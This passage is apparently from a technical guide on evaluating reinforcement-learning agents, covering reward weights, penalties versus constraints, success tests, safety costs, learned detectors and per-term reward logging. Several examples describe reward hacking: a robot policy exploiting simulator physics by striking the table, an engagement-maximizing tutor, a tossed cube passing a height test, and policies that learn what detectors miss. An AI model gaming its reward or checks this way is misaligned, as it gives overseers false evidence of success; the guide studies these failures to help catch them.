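One of the two rewards comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues about crossing intersections where the car can't see all the traffic. It subtracts 0.01 per 0.2-second time step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, which gives a return of 0.8. A crash halfway gives −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit gives −1. Compared with waiting, a crash loses 9.1 and a success gains 1.8, so the car breaks even at about five successful crossings per crash. On a route of about 20 metres, driving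 therefore scores at least as well as staying parked if the car covers at least 0.11 km per collision. With discounting at 0.99 per step, the figure would be about 0.14 km.

The strictest of the nine was LeTS-Drive's, at 1.02 km per collision. (The appendix prints a return of −515.71 for the crash, which would give only 0.20 km. This looks like a misprint, because the reward formula gives about −2,342, and that value does lead to 1.02 km.)

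For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk teenage drivers by taking the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplying it by 37, the estimated added risk from being over the legal alcohol limit. Under all nine rewards, a policy that crashes that often would still count as acceptable. Under LeTS-Drive's reward, so would a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often.

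The comparison is rough. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where public-road standards don't apply, and several route lengths are guesses. Police reports also miss minor bumps that a simulator would count. But even in the best case, these problems would have to account for a factor of 2,000. The figures also describe the rewards, not the trained cars, which may drive much more safely than their reward requires because avoiding crashes can earn them more reward for distance. Still, the figures show that a high return under these rewards is poor evidence of safe driving.

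A realistic crash penalty could stop the car from learning at all, because an untrained policy crashes constantly and would do best to stay parked. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest either starting from a better policy or beginning with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The second option works as temporary shaping, but the changing weight brings back the logging problem. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists combining objectives and resolving conflicts between them among the main difficulties of reward design for driving.

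### SafeLife's composite score

Evaluation scores can have the same fault as training rewards. SafeLife, a benchmark by Wainwright and Eckersley, tests whether agents can do a task without damaging their surroundings. Its levels are grids based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so one careless step can destroy a whole pattern. The tasks are to create patterns, remove them, or find the exit. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) grades agents on both reward and side effects, and describes its baseline agents as "performant but not safe".

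*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that SafeLife measures side effects by letting the grid run on after the episode ends and averaging its state over a number of steps, because a disturbance can keep spreading after the agent has finished. SafeLife also provides a separate per-step penalty for training, which Wainwright and Eckersley include directly in the reward.

Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for logging training runs, ran a public version of the benchmark. In *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments*, the company tracks success, reward, episode length and side effects separately, and also combines the last three into a score:

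$$\text{score}=75R+25\Big(1-\frac{L}{1000}\Big)-200S$$

Here $R$ is the share of the available reward that the agent collected, $L$ the number of steps it took and $S$ the share of existing patterns that it disrupted. An agent that does nothing scores about 0 and a near-perfect one about 100. The formula sets a trade-off between reward and disruption that is separate from the penalty used in training. Disrupting another 1 per cent of the patterns cancels out the gain from collecting about 2.7 per cent of the available reward.

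Very different agents can therefore get the same score. An agent that collects 80% of the reward in 400 steps while disrupting 30% of the patterns scores 60 + 15 − 60 = 15. Another that uses all 1,000 steps, collects 20% of the reward and disrupts no patterns also scores 15. Scores also aren't comparable between the three tasks.

*Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports results for agents trained with a range of penalty weights. When the task was to create patterns, agents achieved either fairly high reward or low side effects, but never both. All of them had negative scores, and an agent that did nothing would have scored higher.

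In the pattern-removal task, the exact penalty weight made little difference to reward or side effects as long as it was small. Above about 0.35, reward fell quickly, and at slightly higher weights side effects dropped almost to zero because the agents had stopped attempting the task. No weight in between worked well, since safety improved only after performance had collapsed. In the exit-finding task, larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but these remained substantial at every weight. No agent reliably learned to go through the robust patterns and avoid the fragile ones.

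The results come from one benchmark and a few algorithms, so a better learner might find policies that these algorithms missed. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that some penalty weight in a sweep must produce a safe and capable agent.

### A penalised learner with unchanged costs

Adding a penalty to the training reward may not change the trained policy. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) trains simulated tutoring systems to choose what a student studies next. The reward measures engagement, and three costs record when engagement isn't matched by learning: too little progress towards mastery, too little mental effort, and engagement without any learning. The paper's method, also called MC-CPO, allows a topic only after the student has mastered its prerequisites, and uses Lagrangian multipliers to limit the costs.

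They compared it with a learner that had no constraints and with one whose reward subtracted 0.5 times the progress cost and 1 times the cost for engagement without learning. These are the averages over ten random seeds in a simulation with 15 topics:

| Learner | Engagement return | Too little progress | Too little effort | Engagement without learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 34.64 | 0.917 | 19.02 | 27.14 |
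| Penalised | 34.64 | 0.917 | 19.02 | 27.14 |
| MC-CPO | 32.73 | 0.871 | 9.69 | 23.14 |

The penalised learner matches the unconstrained one in every figure, including the standard deviation of the return. MC-CPO would come last in a table that showed only the engagement return, and the word "penalised" would suggest a safety benefit even though the penalty did not reduce the costs.

Olukola and Rahimi conclude that additive penalties may not work when learning gains are small and rare, but their data support this only weakly. Two networks trained on different rewards should differ at least slightly, so identical results suggest that the penalty never affected training, even though they report checks confirming it was active. They describe the penalty as small compared with the engagement reward, but the weighted costs in their table add up to about 27.6, against a return of 34.64. If the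 return and costs are discounted in the same way, the penalised objective comes to about 7.0 for the learner trained on it and 9.2 for MC-CPO. The penalised learner would then have done worse on its own objective than a method trained on a different one, which suggests that training failed rather than that the weight was badly chosen.

There are other reasons for caution. The paper describes the shaping term as a penalty on costs in one place and as a bonus for mastery gains in another. A third baseline, which filters out unsuitable topics after training, has the same figures as the other two. The baselines' results on XES3G5M, a data set from a Chinese mathematics platform, are the same as those from the simulation.

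The paper's headline measure, an index of reward hacking, multiplies engagement by the overall size of the violations. Like any composite, it can improve while an individual cost gets worse. On data from Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese learning platform, MC-CPO lowered the index by 18.4%, but of the three costs, only engagement without learning fell, from 23.92 to 22.28. The effort cost stayed at 12.378, and the progress cost rose from 0.674 to 0.707. MC-CPO did not meet all three budgets with any of the ten seeds on this data set, and it met them with only 20% of seeds on XES3G5M.

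### Penalties or constraints

Penalties work with any standard algorithm, need no second learning process for the multiplier, and are sometimes sufficient. In the smallest of Olukola and Rahimi's test environments, the agent can choose a harmful action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or a useful one with a reward of 0.6 and no cost. Any penalty weight above 0.4 gives the useful action the higher penalised reward, and the paper uses weights of 0.5 and 1. Olukola and Rahimi list a penalised learner among the methods for this test but don't include it in their results tables.

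Quint and colleagues found that fixed penalties could work well in larger environments too. In the Atari game Breakout, they penalised the agent for moving in the same direction four times in a row. Violations fell from 13.59 to 0.45 per 100 steps, while the mean score rose from 272 to 297. For a simulated running robot that they penalised for jerking its joints back and forth, a moderate penalty raised the reward from 1,459 to 2,524 and also reduced violations. The largest penalty cut violations further but lowered the reward to 639. The agents also received an extra input that tracked how close they were to a violation, so the penalties weren't the only change in these experiments. The best penalty weight differed between tasks.

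The case for a penalty is strongest when designers know how much each outcome is worth relative to the others. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome of driving in money, so that the terms of the reward share a unit and need no weights. Deaths already have an official value in the US, where the Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If the prices are right, the designer wants the agent to trade one outcome against another, and the sum is a sensible objective.

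Designers often don't know the right weight before training, though, which is why Ray and colleagues proposed a safety budget. *Position* adds that a fixed penalty solves a different problem from the constrained one. The delivery robot shows how the two can differ. If A and B are the only policies available, any weight below 2.86 selects B, with 1.5 collisions per episode, and any weight above it selects A, with 0.1. If the budget is 0.5 collisions per episode, no fixed weight makes full use of it. A constrained learner could choose B at random in about 29% of episodes and A in the rest, which would use the budget exactly and deliver in 76% of episodes. A building manager might well prefer to use A every time, but that would mean the budget was wrong, which the manager can see from the budget itself.

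In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) compared constraining a learner's actions with penalising violations in simulated motorway driving. Their method rules out actions that would break a constraint, both when the car acts and when the learner estimates future reward. The constraints covered safe lane changes, keeping right and a limit of two lane changes in ten seconds. They also tried 50 combinations of weights for penalties in the reward and another 50 for penalties in the training loss. With both kinds of penalty, the car either drove fast and broke many constraints or drove slowly and broke few. Only the constrained learner met every constraint at every time step, and it also drove fast.

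The comparison favours constraints more than it should. The penalised reward included a penalty for every lane change, while the constraint allowed two in ten seconds. It also included a penalty for being in any lane but the rightmost, even when the rule allowed overtaking. Part of the gap may therefore come from penalising behaviour that the constraints allowed. Kalweit and colleagues call the second baseline Lagrangian, but its weights came from a random search and stayed fixed during training, so the experiment doesn't test adaptive multipliers.

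Adaptive multipliers also have problems. Quint and colleagues trained a standard Lagrangian learner on twelve Safety Gym tasks, with a budget of 25, and compared it with the same algorithm without constraints. In one task, it kept 92% of the unconstrained return but also 93% of the violations. In another, it had less than 1% of both, so it avoided violations by doing almost none of the task.

Even a designer who trusts the dollar value that a reward assigns to collisions needs separate counts outside training. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies that test autonomous cars to report every collision and the miles driven per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the car's autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A company could train its cars on a reward in dollars, but it couldn't calculate either figure from the total reward.

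## Defining the success test and the safety costs

Success and collision rates depend on how success and collision are defined. Engineers should settle both definitions before training starts, because there are usually several reasonable options and, after training, they know which one favours their method.

### The success condition

A success test starts with a condition on the state of the world and a numerical tolerance. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand on eight tasks. One task is to pour a ball from a small cup into a big one. Success requires the ball to be within 5 centimetres horizontally of the big cup's centre and within the cup's height of 12 centimetres. A wider tolerance would raise the success rate even if the robot behaved the same way,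 so the tolerance should be based on the task (here, the size of the cup), not on early results.

The definition of the success test also includes the starting states. In the lightbulb task, the simulated bulb starts about one and a half turns from completion, and its position varies. For the test on the real robot, Yu and colleagues unscrewed the bulb by one turn and kept its horizontal position fixed. The policy they set out to improve succeeded in 0% of simulated episodes and in four of eight real ones. They attribute such gaps to the wider range of conditions in simulation, so the two success rates are for tasks of different difficulty.

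A paper can compare methods under different time limits without reporting the difference. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains models that turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements, and tests them on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles. Its baselines include AEGIS, a filter that corrects unsafe actions, and SafeVLA, a constrained learner. AEGIS never completed two of the longer tasks and averaged exactly 500 steps on each, which suggests a limit of 500. SafeVLA averaged 584 steps on one of the same tasks. If the limits did differ, SafeVLA had at least 84 more steps in which it could finish the task or hit something.

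These longer tasks have two parts, such as putting both the soup and the cream cheese in a basket. An evaluator has to decide whether completing only one part counts as failure or half a success. With half credit, a 50% success rate could come from a robot that always completes just one part, or from one that completes both parts in half its trials and neither in the rest. It's clearer to require both parts for success and report the share of completed parts separately.

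### Success once and success at the end

The success condition also needs a rule for when it must hold. *Success-once* counts an episode as a success if the condition holds on at least one time step, and *success-at-end* counts it only if the condition holds on the last step. The rule may also require the condition to hold for a minimum period.

In another of the tasks from Yu and colleagues, the robot picks up a small cube, and the condition is that the cube is at least 20 centimetres high. Suppose a robot makes 20 attempts of ten seconds each, with these results:

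| What happened to the cube | Attempts | Once | At end | For one second at any time | For the whole last second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifted early and held to the end | 9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Held up for two seconds, then dropped | 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Slipped as soon as it reached 20 cm | 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| Lifted half a second before time ran out | 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
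| Never reached 20 cm | 5 | no | no | no | no |
| **Success rate** | **20** | **75%** | **50%** | **60%** | **45%** |

The robot did the same thing in every column, yet its success rate ranges from 45% to 75%. Success-once is never lower than success-at-end, and the 25-point difference here comes from the five attempts in which the robot lost the cube. Those attempts are failures if the robot has to hand the cube to someone. Success-once makes more sense for results the robot can't undo, such as ringing a doorbell.

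Many environments end the episode as soon as the success condition holds. The two rates are then identical, because none of the five cubes has time to fall. The evaluation also misses any collision that would have happened later. To learn whether the robot keeps hold of the cube, an evaluator has to let the episode continue after success.

### Why the test needs its own code

The shaping code usually computes the distance to the goal already, and a success test that reuses this distance will share its errors. Suppose the door robot's software works out its distance to the door from the turns of its wheels. If the wheels spin on a wet floor, the computed distance falls while the robot stands still. The shaping term rewards the spinning, and the success test records an arrival once the computed distance drops below half a metre. A test that used the robot's true position from the simulator,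 or a sensor in the door frame, would expose the error. With shared code, an engineer who retunes the shaping can also change the success rate without noticing.

Engineers can check the success test before training by setting up states by hand. For the cube, these might be the cube on the table, the cube in the robot's grip at 19 and at 21 centimetres, and the cube tossed into the air. A tossed cube passes any test that checks only height, at least under success-once. The test's author may decide that this doesn't matter, but it is better to decide before training produces a policy that tosses the cube.

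### What to count as a cost

A safety cost can count events or time. *SafeDojo* records both the share of episodes without any collision and the average number of time steps that the arm spends in contact with an obstacle. Its starting model, which had not been trained with reinforcement learning, collided in 38% of episodes when it put milk in a basket and in 48% when it moved a bowl from a small dish to a plate. These collision rates are similar, but the average contact time was 1.06 steps per episode for the milk and 51.92 for the bowl. Dividing by the share of episodes with a collision gives about 3 steps per colliding episode for the milk and 108 for the bowl.

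The choice between counting collisions and counting contact time can also reverse which policy ranks as safer. On the task with the soup and the cream cheese, the starting model collided in 62% of episodes. After training with PPO on the task reward alone, it collided in 76%, but contact fell from 34.2 to 27.0 steps per episode. Counting collisions is better when the first touch does the damage, as with a glass vase, and counting time is better when harm builds up with exposure, as with heat. Safety Gym's default cost counts time, so a robot that stands in one danger zone for 25 steps has the same cost as one that enters 25 zones for one step each.

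Neither measure captures severity. *SafeDojo* lists this as a limitation because its collision labels are binary and omit contact force and near misses. A simulator can usually report the peak force of each contact, and an evaluator can log it next to the count.

Each constraint's cost should also be recorded separately. Safety Gym has five kinds of element that designers can constrain: danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects. At every time step it returns a cost for each kind, plus an aggregate that is either their sum or 1 if any cost is above zero. A robot that knocks a vase while standing in a danger zone therefore incurs an aggregate cost of 2 or 1 on that step, depending on a setting. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues used the aggregate that is at most 1 and set a single budget for it. That keeps the comparison simple, but nobody can tell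 from the total whether a robot drove through danger zones or into moving objects. Separate costs also allow separate budgets, such as zero collisions with people and a few brushes against furniture.

Some violations aren't recorded in any channel. One of Safety Gym's easier environments contains a vase that the robot can hit without incurring a safety cost. The designers chose to leave that cost out, but in real systems such omissions happen by oversight. In a task from Yu and colleagues, the robot has to push a small ball into a goal. FPO, one of the methods they compared, learned to strike the table hard with the robot's hand and trap the ball through a quirk of the simulated contact physics. It succeeded 91.1% of the time in simulation, where the next best method reached 52.8%, but only 20% of the time on the real robot. Yu and colleagues call the behaviour unsafe for the hardware. The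 success condition concerns only the ball's position, so it doesn't detect a blow to the table. Catching such a blow requires setting a force limit before training or watching the videos afterwards, and it is worth listing in advance the kinds of harm that only the videos would reveal.

### The budget and its horizon

For some constraints, the right budget is zero. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) criticise positive budgets, such as the 25 that researchers have used with Safety-Gymnasium. They accept such budgets for soft constraints like battery use or wear. But if any violation is a catastrophe, a positive budget is unacceptable and becomes one more setting to tune.

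A zero budget also removes the weakness of averages, by which one terrible episode can hide among 99 clean ones. Costs are never negative, so their expected sum can be zero only if violations have probability zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]=0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{P}\big[c_t>0\ \text{for some}\ t\big]=0$$

Such a budget has to be achievable. If a passer-by can walk into a stationary robot, every policy has a positive expected cost, so the designer should count only contacts that the robot caused. Test episodes without violations can't prove that the budget is met, because they only put an upper bound on the violation rate.

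With a positive budget, the horizon matters as much as the number. Wagner and colleagues discount costs, while Ray and colleagues add them up undiscounted. At a discount factor of 0.99, a collision on step 300 counts for about 0.049. A discounted budget of 0.05 would therefore permit a collision in every single episode, provided it came late enough. (At a budget of zero, discounting makes no difference.)

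The definition should also state whether violations during training count. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022), a set of 16 simulated environments, excludes them by evaluating only the trained policy, with exploration noise switched off. Gronauer argues that this suits policies trained in simulation and then moved to a real robot. If a robot learns on a real factory floor, violations during training should count too, because those collisions can also injure people.

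### Safety Gym's three measures

Safety Gym, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2019, was built for that second situation. A simulated robot moves through a cluttered area and has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. The layout changes at random in every episode. Reward and cost are separate functions, and Ray and colleagues report three measures:

- the average return per episode;
- the average cost per episode, which the budget limits;
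- the cost rate, which is all the cost since training began divided by the number of time steps.

The average training episode stayed within budget if $\rho_c T_{\text{ep}}\le d$, where $\rho_c$ is the cost rate, $T_{\text{ep}}$ is the average episode length and $d$ is the budget. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, the cost rate can be at most 0.025. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has limitations. A run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and in a very long run, low costs later on can offset high costs at the start.

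Their rule for comparing agents puts safety first. Any agent that breaks the budget ranks below every agent that keeps it. Between two that keep it after equally long training, one is better only if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other. These are some of their averages over 18 environments, scaled so that PPO without constraints scores 1 on everything:

| Method | Return | Cost above budget | Cost rate |
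|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO, which recalculates its penalty at every update, has more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method but ranks below both because it is well over budget. The two Lagrangian methods can't be ranked against each other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate. Both are also slightly over budget, but Ray and colleagues count violations within noise of zero as compliance. This is sensible, but the size of that allowance should also be fixed in advance.

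### When the return column is itself shaped

None of the three measures is a success rate. The return comes closest, but it includes the progress bonus, an optional term that all the benchmark environments use. Safety-Gymnasium's return also combines its distance reward with the bonus for reaching a goal.

Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for each metre the robot gains towards a goal and 1 for each goal it reaches, and a new goal appears whenever the robot reaches the old one. Reaching four goals a metre apart gives a return of 4 × (1 + 1) = 8, and so does reaching two goals three metres apart, since 2 × (3 + 1) = 8. If goals are placed at random, these differences in distance average out over many episodes in one environment. Even then, a mean return of 8 could come from a robot that always reaches four goals or from one that reaches eight in half its episodes and makes no progress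 in the rest. When a task has a series of goals, the evaluator has to define success, for instance as reaching at least one goal in the time allowed, and should also log the number of goals reached.

Gronauer uses the same mixture in his version of the goal task. With a simulated car, three of four constrained algorithms stayed within budget, but their returns were only 2% to 4% of what an unconstrained algorithm achieved. Presumably these cars reached very few goals, but the exact number can't be calculated from the return.

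Yu and colleagues come much closer to a return that means success. The task reward in training is the same condition that they use for evaluation, with one addition in the dishrack task:

| Task | Task reward in training | Success condition |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a bottle | 10 for lifting it to the target height | Bottle at least 0.25 m high |
| Screw in a lightbulb | 10 for turning it until it stays on | More than one full turn in total |
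| Pour a ball into a cup | 10 for the ball being in the big cup | Ball within 0.05 m of the centre and within the cup's height |
| Place a plate in a dishrack | 50 for the plate being in the slot in the right pose, plus a term with weight 2 for moving the arm back afterwards | Plate in the slot, in the right position and orientation |

Every task also has small penalties on joint speed and abrupt changes of action, so even here the total isn't exactly a success rate. If the environment adds the 10 on every step where the condition holds, an early lift also scores higher than a late one.

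Such a sparse reward works here because training starts from a policy that has already learned some skill from human demonstrations. But the same condition defines both the reward and the success test, so the reward can't serve as an independent check on the test. A policy that meets the condition in an unintended way, like the one that struck the table, scores well on both.

### Learned detectors

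Outside a simulator there is often no record of the true state, so researchers train models to detect success or danger. *SafeDojo* trains its policy inside a video model that predicts what the camera would see, and uses two separate detectors. An image classifier detects from each predicted frame whether the task is complete, and a much smaller network estimates the probability of contact for each of the next eight steps. Both were trained on simulated episodes, half of which included collisions. The published success and collision rates come from tests in the simulator and on real robots, so they don't depend on these detectors.

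The success classifier labeled 96.5% to 99.9% of held-out frames correctly, depending on the group of tasks. Because successful frames are rare, a classifier can reach high accuracy without detecting any of them. If 3% of frames show success, a classifier that labels every frame unsuccessful is right 97% of the time. For the contact detector, the paper reports an area under the ROC curve of 91.3% to 97.0%, which is the chance that a random step with contact gets a higher score than a random step without. The detector ranks steps well, but an evaluator also needs to know how many collisions it misses and how many false alarms it raises at a given threshold.

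False alarms add up over an episode. If a detector wrongly flags one clean step in a thousand, and its errors are independent, about 21% of clean 240-step episodes will contain at least one false alarm. An evaluator who knows the error rates for whole episodes can correct for them. Let $q$ be the share of episodes that the detector flags, $h$ the share of true violations that it catches and $f$ the share of clean episodes that it flags by mistake. The true violation rate is then

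$$v=\frac{q-f}{h-f}$$

With $h=0.9$ and $f=0.05$, a flagged share of 13.5% corresponds to a true rate of 10%. This holds only if the detector has these error rates on the policy under test, and a policy trained against a detector may well have learned to do things the detector misses.

A safety cost can be poorly chosen even when the contact detector is perfect. *SafeDojo* averages the 16 highest contact probabilities in an episode and sets a budget of 0.2 for that average. An episode with certain contact on three steps and none on the others has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within budget. In one task, the chosen policy had a predicted cost of 0.101, about half the budget, but collided in 28% of its test episodes. *SafeDojo* states that staying within this budget doesn't establish that the original constraint holds in deployment.

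Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, measured what happens when a learned score decides which behaviour to keep. They used 384 starting states, each with an existing training example and four alternatives. Every candidate was a sequence of at most eight commands, or 0.4 seconds of movement. A video model predicted how each candidate would look, and a reward model scored the predicted video. The researchers also ran every candidate in the simulator and calculated a reference score for progress, correctness, handling, safety and smoothness.

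In 310 of the 384 cases, one of the alternatives had the highest predicted score. When executed, 219 of these 310 alternatives were worse than the example they would have replaced. Many of the losses must have been small, because the average reference score of the selected candidates still rose from 0.444 to 0.460. Only 23 of the 310 were severe overestimates, which Kong and colleagues define as a predicted score of at least 0.58, a true score of at most 0.42 and a gap of at least 0.20.

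A second model, the auditor, was trained to spot these severe cases and had an area under the ROC curve of 0.77. The 20% of candidates it rated riskiest included 14 of the 23 severe cases, so rejecting that 20% would have let the other nine through.

Better video only partly solves the problem. When Kong and colleagues trained the reward model on recordings of the actual runs instead of predictions, it picked the best candidate in 51% of cases, up from 33%. Its choice was still worse than the existing example in 165 of the 384 cases. Anyone who uses a learned detector as the official success test should therefore have people label a sample of episodes from the final policy, including some that the detector scored highly. They should publish the detector's misses and false alarms with the results.

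## Logging the reward term by term

Once engineers have defined the success test and the safety costs, the training code has to record, for every episode, whether it succeeded, its safety costs, and how much each reward term contributed to its return. This record, called a *reward decomposition log*, lets a reader tell apart the door robot's two episodes with a return of 9.

### Building the record

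Every reward term has a raw value, such as metres gained or people hit, and a weight. At each step, the code multiplies the two and adds the product to a running sum for that term:

```
start of episode:
    raw[k] = 0 and part[k] = 0 for every reward term k
    cost[j] = 0 for every constraint j
    received = 0, steps = 0, success_once = no

every step, before the environment resets:
    for every reward term k:
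        x = raw value of term k on this step
        raw[k]  += x
        part[k] += weight[k] * x
    for every constraint j:
        cost[j] += cost of constraint j on this step
    received += reward that the learner was given
    success_now = success test on the new state
    if success_now: success_once = yes
    steps += 1

end of episode, still before the reset:
    compare the sum of part[] with received
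    write one row: raw[], weight[], part[], received,
        success_once, success_now, cost[], steps,
        reason for ending, version of the reward code,
        checkpoint, random seed
```

Here are the main fields for the door robot's two episodes, with invented step counts and version number:

| Field | Episode with a collision | Episode that stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival (raw × weight) | 1 × 4 = 4 | 0 × 4 = 0 |
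| Metres gained | 10 × 1 = 10 | 9 × 1 = 9 |
| People hit | 1 × (−5) = −5 | 0 × (−5) = 0 |
| Sum of the parts | 9 | 9 |
| Reward the learner received | 9 | 9 |
| Success | yes | no |
| Safety cost (people hit) | 1 | 0 |
| Steps | 64 | 200 |
| Reason for ending | reached the door | time limit |
| Reward code | version 3f9c2e | version 3f9c2e |

The number of people hit appears twice so that the safety cost column still counts collisions in the same way if the designer later changes or removes the penalty.

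The log needs one row per episode because averaging discards which values occurred together. If half of all episodes succeed and half include a collision, the averages can't show whether these are the same episodes. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since a million rows of twenty numbers take about 80 megabytes at four bytes per number. The same layout works for logs from simulated and real robots and for audit logs of language models.

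### What the libraries record by default

Common training libraries record only part of this. *Logger*, a documentation page for the widely used Stable-Baselines3 library, lists the mean reward and mean length of training episodes, by default over the last 100. The library can also log a success rate, but only if the environment supplies a flag named `is_success` and the user asks the software to keep it. The page lists no safety cost or individual reward terms. Even if an environment computes these values, they may not reach the log. In a discussion about the predecessor of Isaac Lab, a robot simulation framework, Mayankm96 (2024) thought that Stable-Baselines3 users would have to write their own callback, a function that runs during training, to record them.

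OmniSafe, a library for constrained reinforcement learning, logs each episode's return, safety cost and length as separate entries and writes them to a file. It can also save the run's configuration. Its example has no entries for success or reward terms. *Logger*, from a similar library called SafePO, gives a short script that sums reward and cost separately. The script merges termination by the environment and the time limit into one variable, so anyone who copies it should add a column for why the episode ended.

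Robot simulation frameworks make the terms easier to log because they build the reward from named parts. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* defines each reward term as a separate function that users register by name. Isaac Lab's managers, the components that handle rewards, observations and so on, return logging information when an environment resets. A smaller framework, mjlab, adopted this design. Its *Rewards* describes a log with a separate entry for each term, which records the term's sum over the episode divided by the episode's duration.

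mjlab has separate metrics for logging a quantity without training on it, and these carry no weight. Adding the quantity as a reward term with a weight of zero does not work. neverorfrog's *task layer*, a third-party guide, shows that the code skips such terms. By default, mjlab averages metrics over the steps of an episode. A success flag that is 1 only on the last five steps of a 100-step episode therefore becomes 0.05, which is the share of time spent in success and not a success rate.

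In PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, *RewardSum* keeps a running episode total for each reward the user names. If the user names none, it tracks only the combined reward.

### Checking that the parts add up

The parts should add up to the reward that the learner received. It's best to check this at every step, because errors in opposite directions can cancel over an episode:

$$\Big|\,r_t-\sum_k w_{k,t}\,x_{k,t}\,\Big|\le\varepsilon$$

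Here $r_t$ is the reward the learner received at step $t$, $x_{k,t}$ is the raw value of term $k$, $w_{k,t}$ is its weight, and $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for rounding. The code should read $r_t$ from the learner's own memory. In the code that neverorfrog reproduces, a single loop adds each weighted value to both the total and the log, so the two always agree. If other software changes the reward before it reaches the learner, the total and the log still agree, and comparing them doesn't reveal the change.

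Clipping is one such change. *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, a guide to the LeggedGym-Ex framework for walking robots, describes code that adds each term to the log and then optionally raises a negative total to zero. Suppose a robot earns 0.3 for speed and loses 0.5 for energy use on each of 100 steps. The logged terms add up to −20, but the learner received 0. The terms are still worth logging because they show that using more energy on those steps would not have lowered the reward. Logging the correction, here +20, in an extra column makes the total match what the learner received.

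Some training code also divides the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation. If the logger records the terms after this division, a collision with a penalty of 5 appears as −0.5 when the estimate is 10 and as −2.5 after it falls to 2. The logged collision penalty would grow fivefold even if the number of collisions stayed the same. Engineers should log the terms before the division and record the divisor separately.

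Many projects train on hundreds of copies of an environment at once, and each copy resets as soon as its episode ends. Gymnasium, a standard interface for environments, includes a recorder that adds the last step's reward before it writes the episode total. A recorder that writes the total first would lose that reward, which for the door robot includes the arrival bonus. If the code computes a progress term after the reset, it compares a robot near the door with one back at its dock, and the last step appears to undo nearly ten metres of progress. Some loggers also reuse old values when no copy has finished an episode since the last update, so the curve looks steady even though there are no new data.

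Dividing by episode length is misleading if the code uses the maximum length for every episode. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per second for keeping to its target speed, in episodes of at most 20 seconds. If it falls after 5 seconds, the sum is 5. Dividing by the actual length gives 1, and dividing by the maximum gives 0.25. As the robot learns to stay upright, the figure divided by the maximum rises from 0.25 to 1, although the robot keeps to its speed no better than before. An energy penalty of 0.2 per second would go from −0.05 to −0.2 and appear to get worse. The mjlab documentation gives the divisor only as "the episode duration", so users should check the code to see which duration it means.

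Dividing by the actual episode length also has drawbacks. The *Training Metrics* guide for RLinf, another training framework, warns that reward divided by episode length is hard to read as performance, and recommends the success rate instead. If the only reward is 1 for success, a robot that succeeds at step 50 gets 0.02 and one that succeeds at step 200 gets 0.005. The mean return also can't be recovered from the mean reward rate and the mean length. Suppose one episode lasts 2 seconds and has a return of 2, or 1 per second, and another lasts 20 seconds and has a return of 60, or 3 per second. Multiplying the mean rate by the mean length gives 22, but the mean return is 31. Logging the plain sum of rewards and the number of steps avoids both problems.

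Each row includes the weights because the version of the reward code doesn't identify the reward if the weights are in a separate settings file or change on a schedule. The logged weights should be the ones the code actually applies. LeggedGym-Ex multiplies every weight by the duration of a step, and so does mjlab unless the user turns this off. At 50 steps per second, a weight of 5 then acts as 0.1. According to mjlab, the purpose is to make returns independent of the simulation's frequency. This works for terms that build up over time, such as energy use, but not for events that last one step. For example, mjlab's built-in penalty for episodes that end in failure would be a quarter as large at 200 steps per second as at 50.

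### Which term drives the return

A term's share of the mean return shows how much of the total it supplies. It doesn't show whether the term separates good episodes from bad ones, which is a question about variance. Let $R_k$ be the contribution of term $k$ to an episode and $R$ the total. The term's share of the variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R_k,R)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}$$

The covariance in the numerator measures how far the term and the total rise and fall together. Since the total is the sum of the terms, these shares add up to 1. For the door robot's three original episodes, with returns of 14, 9 and 9, they come out as follows:

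| Term | Mean contribution | Share of mean return | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 2.67 | 25% | 40% |
| Metres gained | 9.67 | 91% | 10% |
| People hit | −1.67 | −16% | 50% |

The progress term makes up nearly all of the return but hardly affects which episodes score higher, because the robot covers at least nine metres in every episode. Half of the variance comes from a single collision. Three episodes illustrate the arithmetic, but a real estimate needs many more. Some of the variance will also reflect luck, such as a crowded corridor, rather than the policy's behaviour.

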